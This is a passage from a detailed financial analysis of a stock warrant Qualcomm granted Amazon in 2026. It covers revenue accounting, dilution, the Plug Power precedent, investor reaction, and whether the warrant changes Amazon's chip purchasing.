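| Intrinsic value at $180 | $469 million | 0.8% |
| Estimated fair value at $170 | $1.66 billion | 2.8% |
| Intrinsic value at $250 | $2.2 billion | 3.7% |
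| Aggregate exercise price, mistaken for a value | $4.03 billion | 6.7% |

Amazon gets warrant rights worth about $2.80 for every $100 it pays, based on the fair-value estimate. A reader who mistook the $4 billion for the warrant's value would think Qualcomm was giving a 6.7% rebate, more than twice the estimated rate.

The 2.8% is a value in 2026 divided by payments that Amazon would make over ten years. If Amazon paid $6 billion at the end of each year, the $60 billion would be worth about $49 billion today at a 4% interest rate, and the rebate would be 3.4%.

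The average rebate is also higher if Amazon buys less, because it received the first 3.75 million shares before making most of its payments. Assuming even vesting, Amazon would earn rights worth about $960 million on $30 billion of purchases, or 3.2% of what it paid, and about $485 million on $10 billion, or 4.9%. The rebate on each further purchase is lower than these averages because they include the first shares, which Amazon keeps whatever it does next.

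## How does the warrant change Qualcomm's reported sales and profit?

US accounting rules treat the warrant as a price cut. When Qualcomm sells chips to Amazon, it has to reduce its reported revenue by the value of the warrant shares that go with the sale. Accountants call this reduction contra-revenue. It lowers pre-tax profit by the same amount, but it doesn't change how much cash Qualcomm receives, because Amazon still pays the full price.

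### How the accounting works

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, covers customer warrants in two standards, ASC 606 on revenue and ASC 718 on payments in shares.

Under ASC 606, a company that gives a customer cash or shares normally counts their value as a reduction in price, unless they are payment for something separate that the customer supplies. Amazon earns the warrant shares by ordering and buying from Qualcomm. Qualcomm also plans to buy more cloud services from Amazon, so part of the warrant could in principle be payment for those, but the reported terms don't link the shares to cloud services.

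ASC 718 then requires Qualcomm to measure the warrant at its fair value on the grant date, broadly the day the two sides agree on the main terms. According to Deloitte's *14.6 Subsequent Measurement and Presentation*, a company does not update this value later if the award counts as equity. A warrant that pays out only in new shares at a fixed price usually counts as equity. So if Qualcomm valued each right at $66.50 in September 2026, as in the Black–Scholes estimate, a right that Amazon earns in 2033 would still reduce revenue by $66.50, whether the stock then trades at $80 or $400.

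If the warrant counted as a liability instead, Qualcomm would have to revalue it every quarter until Amazon exercised it. According to Deloitte, changes in value due to the form of the payment, such as those caused by a rising share price, would appear in the income statement outside revenue.

Under FASB's latest guidance, a company reduces revenue only for shares that the customer will probably earn, as Grant Thornton's *FASB clarifies accounting for share-based consideration* explains. Accountants often take "probable" to mean a chance of at least about 70%. Qualcomm would therefore count the full value of a tranche with an 80% chance of vesting and none of the value of one with a 50% chance.

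Qualcomm subtracts the cost of the shares from its revenue as it reports the sales that earn them. Suppose a tranche of 2 million shares, worth $133 million at $66.50 each, vests once Amazon has paid $10 billion. At first Qualcomm doubts that Amazon will spend that much, so it subtracts nothing for the tranche from the first $4 billion of sales. If Amazon's orders then pick up and Qualcomm decides that vesting is probable, it has to subtract 40% of the cost, or $53 million, at once and spread the other $80 million over the next $6 billion of sales. The change in estimate would slightly lower reported revenue that quarter, even though demand had improved.

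### What the 2025 update changes

FASB clarified these rules in a 2025 update, ASU 2025-04. According to Deloitte, companies had disagreed about how to classify a condition that a customer meets by buying goods. Some called it a performance condition, which requires the company to judge whether the customer will meet it. Others called it a service condition, like a requirement that an employee stay for three years to earn shares. For service conditions, a company could choose to assume that the customer would earn every share and correct the accounts only if the customer failed to.

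The choice could matter a great deal for a warrant like Amazon's. Suppose Qualcomm expects Amazon to buy $10 billion of products by 2036 and the later shares vest evenly with payments. About 7.3 million shares would vest, at a cost of $485 million, so Qualcomm would subtract about $49 million from each $1 billion of sales. If it instead assumed that all 25 million shares would vest and spread their cost over the same $10 billion, it would subtract about $166 million per $1 billion. It would then add back almost $1.2 billion of revenue at the end, when the unearned shares lapsed. KPMG makes the same objection to the old practice in *Share-based consideration payable to a customer* (2025), saying that it delays revenue and may not reflect the economics of the deal.

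Under the update, conditions based on a customer's purchases are performance conditions, according to BDO's *Share-based Consideration Payable to a Customer*. FASB also removed the option to wait for customers to forfeit shares before adjusting revenue. RSM's *FASB issues guidance on share-based consideration issued to a customer* explains that companies now use only the probability test in ASC 718 for share awards, and not ASC 606's limit on estimates of uncertain revenue, which normally stops a company from reporting sales it may have to reverse.

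The update applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, according to Crowe's *FASB ASU Addresses Share-Based Payments to Customers*, though companies may adopt it sooner. Qualcomm's fiscal 2027 began on 28 September 2026, so it doesn't have to apply the update until fiscal 2028, which starts in September 2027. Qualcomm's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to June, lists two accounting changes but not this one. Qualcomm had not yet issued the warrant at that point, so the list gives little guidance on what the company does now. Qualcomm could also treat Amazon's purchases as performance conditions without adopting the update, as some companies already did.

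### An example with $1 billion of chips

Suppose Amazon buys $1 billion of chips that cost Qualcomm $550 million to make, and Qualcomm allocates $28 million of warrant value to the sale, based on the estimated effective rebate of 2.8% for the full warrant. Qualcomm's gross margin before the warrant would be 45%, about what it earned on equipment and services in the June quarter if all its cost of revenues came from them.

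The middle column of the table shows a cash rebate of the same size for comparison.

| In $ million | No incentive | $28 million cash rebate | $28 million of warrant value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from Amazon, after any rebate | 1,000 | 972 | 1,000 |
| Reported revenue | 1,000 | 972 | 972 |
| Cost of the chips | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| Gross profit | 450 | 422 | 422 |
| Gross margin | 45.0% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
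| Cash left after paying for the chips | 450 | 422 | 450 |

The rebate and the warrant have the same effect on revenue and gross profit, but only the rebate takes cash out of Qualcomm. Qualcomm's shareholders bear the cost of the warrant through dilution. To calculate operating cash flow, Qualcomm adds the $28 million back to net income, as it does with shares it gives employees. On the balance sheet, the warrant lowers retained earnings by $28 million and raises paid-in capital, the part of equity that comes from issuing shares, by the same amount, so total equity stays the same, ignoring tax.

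Gross profit falls by 6.2% in the example, more than twice the 2.8% fall in revenue, because the cost of the chips does not change. The percentage drop would be larger on sales with thinner margins. If Qualcomm mainly arranged manufacturing and passed on $850 million of costs, the same $28 million would cut its gross profit by 19%, from $150 million to $122 million.

### Why the first sales may look worse

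The $28 million is an average over the $60 billion, and Qualcomm may have to subtract more from its early sales. It gave Amazon 3.75 million vested shares at the start, worth about $249 million at $66.50 each, in return for an initial purchase commitment. A company that pays a customer in advance can often record the payment as an asset, like a prepaid bill, and subtract it from revenue as it makes the expected sales.

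The yearly effect depends on whether Qualcomm spreads the $249 million over only the purchases in the initial commitment or also includes later purchases it expects. The table shows how much is subtracted from each $1 billion of early sales, again assuming that the other 21.25 million shares vest evenly with payments and that Qualcomm considers the relevant tranches probable.

| Sales that share the cost of the first 3.75 million shares | For the first shares | For later shares | Total per $1 billion, after rounding |
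|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $249 million | $24 million | $273 million |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $24 million | $73 million |
| $9 billion | $28 million | $24 million | $51 million |
| $60 billion | $4 million | $24 million | $28 million |

If the initial commitment is only $1 billion and Qualcomm spreads the cost over that alone, it would report about $727 million of revenue on its first $1 billion of chips for Amazon. An investor could mistake the lower figure for weak early sales, although Amazon would have paid the full $1 billion. In November, Qualcomm repeated its target of $5 billion of data-center revenue in fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes, which did not say whether the target is before or after any deduction for the warrant.

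Companies normally report the fair value of a warrant like this, any asset recorded for it and the timing of its cost in the notes to their financial statements, which belong under Item 8 of Qualcomm's annual report. EconoTimes covers the risks from Apple and memory prices in Qualcomm's filing but not the warrant, so its coverage doesn't include these details or show which sales will bear the cost. The amounts here are therefore estimates, not Qualcomm's own figures.

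#### GAAP and non-GAAP results

Qualcomm publishes two versions of its results, one under the official rules (GAAP) and one with adjustments (non-GAAP). The adjusted version leaves out the cost of shares given to employees, which came to about $2.6 billion in the nine months to June. Qualcomm could argue for leaving out the warrant too, since it is also paid in shares. If it did, in the $1 billion example it would report $972 million of GAAP revenue and $1 billion of non-GAAP revenue, and an investor who compared only the adjusted figures would miss the price cut.

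For the September quarter, EconoTimes reported GAAP revenue of $10.322 billion and non-GAAP revenue of $10.442 billion. The article does not explain the $120 million difference, and the warrant may not have caused it. Amazon's chips were not due to bring in revenue until the December quarter. If Qualcomm had subtracted the cost of the first 3.75 million shares all at once that quarter and left it out of the non-GAAP figure, the difference would probably have been closer to $250 million. Other adjustments could have offset part of that, so the two totals alone don't show whether the warrant contributed.

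### How the warrant enters earnings per share

Companies report basic earnings per share, which uses only shares that already exist, and diluted earnings per share, which also allows for options and warrants. Amazon's warrant shares are included in the basic figure only after Amazon exercises the warrant.

For the diluted figure, Qualcomm uses the treasury-stock method. It assumes that Amazon exercises its vested shares for cash and that Qualcomm spends the cash on buying back stock at the average market price for the period. Only the difference counts. At an average price of $180:

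1. Amazon pays 3.75 million × $161.26, or about $605 million.
2. Qualcomm buys back $605 million ÷ $180, or 3.36 million shares.
3. The diluted count rises by 3.75 million − 3.36 million, or 0.39 million shares.

This gives the same number of shares as a cashless exercise. Qualcomm used 1,069 million diluted shares for the June quarter, when it earned $2.0 billion, or $1.87 a share. Another 0.39 million shares would have lowered earnings per share by less than a tenth of a cent. If the average stock price is below $161.26, Qualcomm leaves the warrant out of the diluted share count, because buying back stock with the cash assumed from exercise would reduce that count.

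Shares with unmet conditions enter the diluted count only if the customer would have earned them with the end of the quarter as the deadline, so Qualcomm can't use a forecast of later purchases. Amazon might, for example, have paid $9 billion toward the tranche of 2 million shares that vests at $10 billion, and probably be going to pay the rest. Qualcomm would already be subtracting the cost of the tranche from revenue, but the diluted count would include none of its shares. Once payments reach $10 billion, the tranche adds about 0.21 million shares to the count if Qualcomm's stock price averages $180.

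Even if all 25 million shares had vested and the stock had averaged $250, the extra 8.9 million shares would have reduced the June quarter's earnings per share by about 1.5 cents. Subtracting $28 million from the revenue on a single $1 billion sale reduces earnings by about 2.6 cents a share before tax. For some years, the warrant will probably affect earnings per share more through lower revenue than through extra shares.

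### How Plug Power reported negative revenue

Plug Power, a US maker of hydrogen fuel cells, gave Amazon a similar warrant in 2017 and reported negative revenue for 2020. That warrant belonged to Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings, which now holds Qualcomm's warrant.

Amazon wanted the fuel cells for warehouse forklifts. It received the right to buy up to 23% of Plug and had to spend $600 million for all the shares to vest, according to Fortune's *Amazon Is Betting Big on Hydrogen Fuel Cell Technology* (2017). Plug was then worth $319 million on the stock market. After the first shares vested, Amazon earned more shares with each $50 million it paid. Plug subtracted the cost of the warrant from its revenue, as Qualcomm must.

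On 31 December 2020, Plug Power waived the conditions that Amazon had not yet met, and the whole third tranche, about 20 million shares, vested that day. Without the waiver, Plug could have spread the cost over years of sales. Once Amazon no longer had to buy anything to earn the shares, Plug had to recognize the cost immediately. Koch (2023), in the business-school case *Plug Power*, attributes the negative revenue to the combination of the rules for share payments, which required this immediate recognition, and the rules for payments to customers, which required Plug to subtract the cost from revenue instead of listing it as an expense.

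Plug first reported revenue of minus $316.3 million for the fourth quarter of 2020 and minus $100.5 million for the full year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Hydrogen Fuel Cell Maker Plug Power Is Being Pummeled* (2021). Yet customers were buying more. Plug Power (2021) said on its earnings call that gross billings, the amounts it had invoiced, rose 42% to $337 million. Plug Power later corrected several years of accounts, which raised 2020 revenue by $7.2 million, to about minus $93 million, but did not change its cash.

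24/7 Wall St. puts the charge for the warrant at $456 million. Plug's billings exceeded the revenue it first reported by only about $438 million, so part of the charge probably appeared elsewhere in the accounts.

The charge was so large partly because Plug's share price rose from about $2 when it announced the deal to about $34 at the end of 2020. The warrant's terms also left the exercise price of the third tranche open until late 2020, when it came to $13.81, so Plug could not fix the value of those shares in 2017, while its stock was cheap.

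Plug's shares later fell far below $13.81. By the end of 2025, Amazon had exercised the warrant for 34.9 million of its 55.3 million shares, according to Plug Power, and the remaining 20.4 million match the third tranche. A company does not get revenue back when a customer never buys its vested shares, so the negative revenue of 2020 came mostly from shares that Amazon has not bought. If Qualcomm's stock stayed below $161.26 until 2036, the warrant would likewise have lowered its reported sales for ten years without Amazon gaining anything from it.

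Qualcomm is much less likely than Plug to report negative revenue. It set one exercise price for all 25 million shares at the start, so it can probably keep using the warrant's September 2026 value even if its stock price multiplies. The warrant also covers about 2.3% of the company, a tenth of the proportion that Plug offered. If Qualcomm waived every remaining condition, the 21.25 million unvested shares would cost it about $1.4 billion at $66.50 each, or 14% of its revenue in the September quarter.

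A waiver could cost more than that, because a company that drops conditions the customer was unlikely to meet has to revalue the shares at the current price. But even if each right were worth $400, the charge would be $8.5 billion, less than one quarter's revenue. Revenue from Amazon alone could turn negative in fiscal 2027, though, because Qualcomm probably expects a little over $1 billion from Amazon that year, and a $1.4 billion charge could exceed it.

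## What does the warrant cost Qualcomm's shareholders, and what do they get?

Shareholders lose value when Amazon receives new shares for less than their market price. If Amazon earned all 25 million shares and paid cash for them, Qualcomm's share count would rise by 2.3%. In return, shareholders get the profit on any chips that Amazon would not have bought without the warrant. About $1.3 billion of such sales would cover the value of the shares that vested when the warrant was issued, if Qualcomm earns a pre-tax profit of 20% on those sales and each warrant share is worth $67, as estimated above.

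### How much the share count could rise

Qualcomm had 1,070 million shares outstanding on 2 November 2026. An investor who owned 1% of the company would own about 0.98% after Amazon paid cash for all 25 million warrant shares. The table shows the smaller effect of a cashless exercise, assuming the whole warrant has vested.

| Share price | New shares in a cashless exercise | Rise in share count | Cost of buying them back |
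|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | 2.6 million | 0.2% | $469 million |
| $250 | 8.9 million | 0.8% | $2.2 billion |
| $322.52 | 12.5 million | 1.2% | $4.03 billion |

The buyback would have the same net cost to Qualcomm if Amazon paid cash. At $250 a share, Qualcomm would receive $4.03 billion from Amazon and spend $6.25 billion to buy back 25 million shares, a net cost of $2.2 billion. Either way, each existing share would lose about $2, or 0.8% of its value.

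### Employee shares and the buyback

Qualcomm gives its employees much more stock than it has offered Amazon. Shares for employees cost it about $2.6 billion in the nine months to June, or roughly $3.5 billion a year. That is about 21 million shares a year at $163, the average price Qualcomm paid for its own stock in fiscal 2026. Most employee awards are free shares, whereas Amazon would need to spend $60 billion to earn the right to buy 25 million shares at $161.26 each.

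In March 2026, Qualcomm authorized $20 billion of share buybacks, on top of about $2.1 billion left from an earlier program. Buying back enough shares to offset the full warrant would use about 2% of the $20 billion at a share price of $180 and 11% at $250.

But Qualcomm already needs most of its buybacks to offset other new shares. It bought back 48 million shares for $7.8 billion in fiscal 2026, according to 凤凰网's *高通第四季度营收同比下降8%，汽车业务营收增89%首破20亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the annual results. Its share count fell by only 1 million, from 1,071 million in early November 2025 to 1,070 million a year later, so it must have issued about 47 million new shares. Employees probably received fewer than half of them. Qualcomm also bought Alphawave and the AI software company Modular that year, and may have paid partly in stock.

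Qualcomm's buybacks have slowed. It spent $5.4 billion on them in the first half of fiscal 2026, then $1.4 billion in the June quarter and $1.0 billion in the September quarter. A buyback authorization doesn't require the company to buy shares, so it can stop at any time. Any money it spends on offsetting the warrant can't be used to reduce the share count further or pay dividends.

### What shareholders give up and what they keep

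Shareholders give up part of any rise in the share price above $161.26. If Amazon earns every share, it receives about 2.3 cents of each dollar the company gains in value above that level. At $250 a share, existing shares would be worth about $95 billion more than at $161.26, and the warrant would cost their owners $2.2 billion of that gain.

The cost depends on the share price and how much Amazon buys. The next table shows Amazon's gain in 2036 in four cases, if it still holds the whole warrant then. "No further purchases" also means no new agreements or orders that would vest shares.

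| Share price in 2036 | No further purchases | $60 billion of payments |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | Nothing | Nothing |
| $250 | $333 million | $2.2 billion |

Shareholders are well protected from dilution if Qualcomm's stock does badly, because Amazon would have no reason to exercise the warrant. If Amazon buys little from Qualcomm, most of the shares under the warrant never vest.

Shareholders have less protection if Qualcomm does well without Amazon. Car chips or a recovery in phone sales could take the shares to $250. Amazon would then gain $333 million on the 3.75 million shares that vested at issue, 15% of the total, even if it had moved all its later orders to another supplier. A cash rebate on each purchase would avoid this problem, but it would cost Qualcomm money regardless of how its shares performed.

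### How many extra sales would pay for the warrant

At $67 each, the rights to the first 3.75 million shares were worth about $251 million. Shareholders recover that amount once Qualcomm has earned it on additional sales, meaning sales it would not have made without the warrant:

additional sales needed = value given to Amazon ÷ pre-tax profit margin

With a 20% margin, $251 million ÷ 0.20 is about $1.3 billion. With a 10% margin, it is $2.5 billion.

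These sales would also earn Amazon more shares. On the straight-line assumption, each $1 billion of payments earns Amazon rights worth about $24 million, which reduces a 20% margin to 17.6% and a 10% margin to 7.6%. The third column of the table accounts for this reduction. The last column gives the additional sales needed to cover the full warrant, worth about $1.66 billion, if Amazon paid $60 billion in total.

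| Pre-tax margin | To cover the shares vested at issue | Allowing for further shares earned | To cover the full warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.5 billion | $3.3 billion | $16.6 billion (28% of $60 billion) |
| 20% | $1.3 billion | $1.4 billion | $8.3 billion (14%) |
| 30% | $0.8 billion | $0.9 billion | $5.5 billion (9%) |

At a 20% margin, shareholders recover the cost of the full warrant if at least one dollar in seven of Amazon's spending is additional. Tax and the wait for profits that arrive late in the ten years would raise these figures somewhat.

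Some of Amazon's early purchases probably don't count. On Qualcomm's July earnings call, Palkhiwala said the company had purchase orders from both its custom-chip customers and had started making wafers, according to LSEG's official transcript, *Q3 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call* (2026). If Amazon is one of the two, it had placed orders at least five weeks before Qualcomm issued the warrant, though it might have done so because it expected the warrant.

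#### What margin Qualcomm expects on custom chips

Qualcomm has not published a margin for its sales to Amazon, but its *Investor Day 2026 Business Update* (2026) describes custom silicon in general as "accretive" to the chip segment's operating margin, meaning that it would raise the average. The segment's pre-tax margin was 26% in the June quarter, and Qualcomm's target for fiscal 2029 is an operating margin of 30%.

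The guidance on gross margin, which counts only the cost of the products, worsened over the summer. In June, Palkhiwala expected the margin on custom silicon to be slightly below the company's average. In July, he told analysts that it would be "significantly lower" than the 48% to 50% that the rest of the chip business normally earns, and that custom silicon would lower the segment's overall gross margin by 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

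These figures allow a rough estimate of the gross margin on data-center products. Suppose the chip segment has $40 billion of revenue in fiscal 2027, about 8% more than in fiscal 2026, and $5 billion of it comes from data centers. To lower the segment's average gross margin by 1.5 to 2 points with one-eighth of its revenue, data-center products must have a gross margin 12 to 16 points below that of the other chips. If the other chips have a 49% gross margin, the figure for data-center products is about 33% to 37%.

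A product with a 35% gross margin could still raise the segment's 26% operating margin, but only if spending on research, selling and administration was less than 9% of its revenue. For Qualcomm as a whole, that spending is about 23% of revenue. A custom chip might need much less, because it has a single buyer, which may do much of the design itself or pay for engineering work. Without such savings, the claim that custom silicon is accretive would be hard to reconcile with the July guidance.

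The 20% margin in the break-even calculation is therefore below what Qualcomm has told investors to expect. A 10% margin is a pessimistic case that could apply if Qualcomm mostly arranged manufacturing for Amazon's own designs and passed on the cost. But Qualcomm has already paid for some of the engineering, so its profit on one more batch of the same chip could be closer to the gross margin. At a 35% margin, about $720 million of additional sales would cover the shares vested at issue, not counting any further shares Amazon earns.

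### Why shareholders did not vote on it

Qualcomm's shares trade on Nasdaq, which requires a shareholder vote only for much larger private issues. Under Nasdaq Listing Rule 5635(d), a company needs shareholder approval to issue shares, or rights to shares, that amount to 20% or more of its existing stock if the price is below a minimum. The minimum is the lower of the last closing price before signing and the average closing price over the five trading days before signing.

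Twenty percent of Qualcomm's stock is about 214 million shares, more than eight times the number in the warrant. Qualcomm could therefore have set a much lower exercise price without a shareholder vote. Nasdaq also requires a vote on a share issue that would hand over control of the company, but the warrant covers 2.3% of the stock, which is far too little to do that.

Qualcomm didn't need shareholders to approve a larger pool of stock either. Its charter allows 6 billion common shares, and it had issued only 1.057 billion by the end of June. Qualcomm is incorporated in Delaware, where the board can generally issue the rest without a shareholder vote. Shareholders who dislike the deal can vote against directors at the annual meeting or sell their shares.

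### Whether Amazon gains influence

Under the reported terms, Amazon gets no vote before it exercises the warrant. The summaries by TMTPost and Sidley do not mention a board seat, a board observer or a right to approve Qualcomm's decisions. Even after exercising the full warrant, Amazon would own less than half the 5% stake that US investors normally have to disclose publicly.

Amazon will have far more influence as a customer than as a shareholder. It can ask for lower prices, priority when chips are scarce, or features that suit its own data centers, and it can threaten to buy its next generation of chips from a competitor. The warrant does little to discourage this, because a $100 million price cut would reduce the value of Amazon's potential stake by at most about $2.3 million.

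### How investors reacted in September

Qualcomm's shares rose by about 3% to 4% on 8 September. Reports of the gain differ because they cover different times of day. 97.9 WEVE reported a gain of more than 7% in early trading, and the Hong Kong Economic Journal recorded a high of $183.49, up 8.7%. Reuters later reported a gain of more than 3%, and OODA Loop reported 4% for the day. The previous close was about $169, so the later figures imply a close near $175.

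A rise of that size added roughly $5 billion to $7 billion to Qualcomm's market value. Investors learned about the chips and the warrant on the same day, so the increase is their estimate of the deal's value after the warrant's cost. It suggests they expected the business to be worth considerably more than the roughly $1.7 billion the full warrant might cost.

However, the price move cannot show whether Qualcomm needed to offer the warrant. Investors may have been responding mainly to the news that a company as large as Amazon had chosen Qualcomm's technology. They would have welcomed that news even more without a warrant. Other news also moves chip shares every day.

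Investors stayed optimistic for at least another week. On 15 September the shares rose 4.3% to a two-month high (Scott, 2026, *Qualcomm (NASDAQ: QCOM) Hits Two-Month High*). By the morning of 5 November, after the quarterly results, they had fallen to $153.54, about 9% below their price before the Amazon announcement.

### The results of 4 November

The fall followed a quarter in which Qualcomm's newer businesses grew but its chips became less profitable. Car-chip revenue rose 89% from a year earlier to $1.99 billion, while revenue from other connected devices rose 4% to $1.89 billion. Adjusted earnings were $2.17 a share, down 28%.

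The chip segment's pre-tax margin fell to 24% in the September quarter from 29% a year earlier, according to Prior (2026) in *Qualcomm's (NASDAQ: QCOM) Chip Margins Crater As Auto Revenue Sets Record*. That is a profit of about $2.2 billion on $9.0 billion of revenue, compared with roughly $2.8 billion the year before. The margin was 31% in the December 2025 quarter, according to Qualcomm's *FY2026 1st Quarter Earnings Release*. Palkhiwala had warned in July that it would drop to between 23% and 25%.

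Prior attributes the decline to the rising cost of wafers, packaging and memory. In July, Palkhiwala had also said that phone makers were choosing cheaper or older Qualcomm chips to offset their spending on memory. Amazon had little to do with the decline, since its chips were not due to bring in revenue until the following quarter.

Reports disagreed on whether revenue met expectations. Wheatley (2026), in *The chips are down*, reported a miss, comparing adjusted revenue of $10.44 billion with an analyst forecast of $10.48 billion. Prior put the forecast at $10.11 billion, which would make the result a clear beat. Prior's figure is more plausible because it is near the middle of the $9.7 billion to $10.5 billion range Qualcomm gave in July. Wheatley also used $10.48 billion for two forecasts of the next quarter, which suggests a mix-up.

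For the December quarter, Qualcomm forecast revenue of $10.4 billion to $11.2 billion and adjusted earnings of $2.15 to $2.35 a share, according to EconoTimes. The midpoint of the earnings range, $2.25, is below the $2.27 that Wheatley says analysts expected. A two-cent shortfall hardly explains an 11% drop in the shares, so investors were probably more worried about margins and phone sales.

#### What management said about Amazon and data centers

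Qualcomm listed the Amazon collaboration among its achievements for the year, according to 凤凰网, and repeated its target of $5 billion in data-center revenue for fiscal 2027. It expects more than $650 million in the December quarter, the first with custom-chip sales. Analysts had forecast $539 million, according to Prior. Qualcomm's forecast covers all data-center customers, so it does not show how much Amazon is buying.

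Wheatley treats the $650 million as revenue Qualcomm had already earned in the September quarter. That is very unlikely, because in June the company expected only about $300 million from data centers in all of fiscal 2026.

The forecast is a good start, but most of the growth would have to come later. If Qualcomm earns $650 million in the December quarter, it needs another $4.35 billion over the following three, an average of $1.45 billion per quarter. Amon told analysts that supply, not demand, was holding the company back: "If I had more supply, I would probably be doing better." He also announced a deal to supply optical connectivity chips to an unnamed large cloud company. The customer may not be Amazon, whose optical agreement was already public.

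If Qualcomm can't get enough wafers or memory, Amazon will also earn its warrant shares more slowly, even if it wants to buy more.

#### Rasgon's warning and the company's answer

Stacy Rasgon, who covers Qualcomm for the research firm Bernstein, called the margin outlook "lousy" after the results. He had raised part of the problem in July, when he asked whether growing data-center sales would offset some of the expected recovery in gross margin. Palkhiwala answered with the figure of 1.5 to 2 points described above.

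Qualcomm argues that most of the pressure is temporary. It is raising prices by a double-digit percentage across its markets, but existing contracts and product cycles delay the effect. Palkhiwala now expects gross margin to return to 48% to 50% by the March quarter, according to Prior. EconoTimes reports that gross margin won't reflect the full price rises until the second half of fiscal 2027, which starts in late March, so the recovery may take longer than Prior's account implies. Palkhiwala also said in July that the weak phone market was costing Qualcomm more than $1.50 a share in earnings, which it could regain once memory prices settle.

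Even if all of this happens, the overall margin could stay below its old range. In July, Palkhiwala put the chip business's margin at 48% to 50% before the effect of custom silicon. If he meant the same in November, the average margin including custom silicon would be about 46% to 48.5%.

A lower gross margin is not necessarily bad for shareholders. Data-center sales of $5 billion at a 35% gross margin would add $1.75 billion of gross profit while lowering Qualcomm's average margin. But Qualcomm is losing Apple's business at the same time. Rasgon estimated Apple's purchases at about $7.5 billion in fiscal 2026, which Palkhiwala called a fair range. Amon told Reuters that revenue outside handsets would "replace Apple entirely", according to Prior.

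Data centers are supposed to supply well over half of that replacement. If the chips Qualcomm sells to Apple earn the 49% gross margin typical of its older business, each $1 billion of lost sales removes $490 million of gross profit, while $1 billion of custom-chip sales adds only about $350 million. Qualcomm could then meet its revenue targets and still earn less, unless custom chips need much less spending on research and sales. Its claim about operating margins depends on that lower spending, and by November it had no custom-chip revenue to support the claim.

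The warrant adds slightly to the pressure on margins. Qualcomm might have to subtract between $51 million and $273 million from its first $1 billion of sales to Amazon, depending on how it spreads the cost of the first shares. If Qualcomm includes that deduction in its chip segment's results, the segment's gross margin would fall by about 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points on $40 billion of revenue.

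## Does the warrant make Amazon buy more, or would it buy anyway?

Amazon would probably buy most of the same chips without the warrant. If the remaining shares vest evenly with payments, each additional $1 billion Amazon spends earns it rights worth about $24 million, or 2.4% of the amount spent. That could settle a choice between two similar offers, but it could not make up for a chip that is much slower or harder to get.

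### What Amazon earns on the next $1 billion

Only the 21.25 million unvested shares can influence Amazon's later orders. Spread evenly over $60 billion of purchases, they come to about 354,000 shares per $1 billion, so the rebate on each further purchase is below the 2.8% average for the full warrant.

| Basis for the value | Value of one right | Earned per $1 billion | Marginal rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
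| Intrinsic value at $153.54 a share | Nothing | Nothing | 0% |
| Intrinsic value at $180 | $18.74 | $6.6 million | 0.7% |
| Estimated fair value at $153.54 | $54 | $19 million | 1.9% |
| Estimated fair value at $170 | $66.50 | $24 million | 2.4% |
| Intrinsic value at $250 | $88.74 | $31 million | 3.1% |
| Intrinsic value at $322.52 | $161.26 | $57 million | 5.7% |

Fair value is the better guide for orders in the next few years. By 2036 the two will be almost the same.

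The warrant gives Amazon more reason to buy chips when Qualcomm's share price is higher, so the incentive is weakest after bad news, when Qualcomm most needs orders.

The real vesting schedule could spread the incentive much less evenly across Amazon's purchases. Suppose a third of the unvested shares, about 7.1 million, vest after each $20 billion Amazon spends. Once Amazon had paid $19 billion, the next $1 billion would earn it rights worth about $471 million at $66.50 each, a 47% rebate. But Amazon would have little reason to hurry, since a right that vests late is worth about as much as one that vests early. It would have a strong reason to buy more only if the 2036 deadline was near and its planned orders would leave it just short of a threshold.

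Amazon earns no more shares for purchases beyond $60 billion. If it expects to spend $70 billion with Qualcomm by 2036, it can move a $1 billion order to another supplier without losing any shares.

### What else decides a chip order

Chips often differ by far more than 2.4%. Amazon's Graviton5 processor offers roughly 40% better performance for the price than x86 chips, the type that Intel and AMD make, according to Futurum. Qualcomm says its inference chips will do 4 to 8 times as much work per watt as rival designs in decoding, the stage in which a model generates its answer piece by piece.

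That claim still needs independent testing. If even a small part of it proves true in Amazon's data centers, Amazon will have a much better reason to buy than the warrant. A 2.4% rebate is too small to make the product worth buying if the claim proves false.

Amazon also has other ways to do the same work. Its Bedrock service pairs Amazon's Trainium chips, which process the user's prompt, with Cerebras chips, which do the decoding. Amazon also uses Nvidia's processors and buys from Marvell and Broadcom.

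Amazon can avoid paying part of a supplier's profit by designing its own chips. At the 35% gross margin estimated earlier for Qualcomm's data-center products, Qualcomm would keep about $350 million of each $1 billion Amazon spends, before its other costs. That is almost 15 times the value of the warrant shares Amazon would earn on the same spending. Amazon couldn't save the full amount, because it would need to pay more engineers and would probably still need outside help with manufacturing. But the cost of designing its own chips matters more to Amazon's decision than the warrant does.

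Supply may be the main limit on Qualcomm's sales in the short run. If Qualcomm is already selling all the data-center chips it can make, as Amon suggested in November, the warrant can't raise its total sales. It might lead Qualcomm's customers to compete for the same chips, but Qualcomm would be paying for demand it couldn't meet.

If Amazon's initial purchase commitment was $1 billion, the first 3.75 million shares, worth about $249 million, amounted to a 25% discount, enough to influence whether Amazon signed at all. However, Amazon had probably placed orders by July, before it received the warrant.

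### Does the warrant make it costlier to switch?

Brendan Burke argued in Futurum that the warrant makes it more expensive "at the margin" for Amazon to move orders away from Qualcomm. Sobhani and Hernandez Tejada of Bloomberg Intelligence made a similar claim about an earlier warrant from Marvell, another designer of custom chips. They wrote in *Marvell's AI Momentum Bolstered by Design Wins, New Contracts* (2024) that it encouraged Amazon to expand its purchases.

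Burke is right, but the extra cost is small. Under even vesting, Amazon gives up about $24 million if it moves a $1 billion order elsewhere, so a rival with an equally good chip has to charge about $976 million to match Qualcomm. The penalty doesn't grow as Amazon buys more, because Amazon keeps the shares it has already earned. Rivals can also offer warrants. Amazon may earn Marvell shares on an order it moves from Qualcomm to Marvell, which would offset some or all of the loss.

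Amazon is more likely to stay with Qualcomm because of the engineering than because of the warrant. A custom chip takes years to design and test, and Amazon has to adapt its servers and software to it. Even without the warrant, if Amazon replaced Qualcomm partway through a generation, it would have to pay for much of this work again and wait for the new chip.

The warrant could have more influence when Amazon chooses a supplier for the next generation of chips, before it has spent much on the design. Amazon may earn a block of shares just for signing up for another chip. If that block were worth $200 million and the chip brought in $4 billion of sales, it would add five percentage points to the rebate on that generation.

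### Why not simply charge less?

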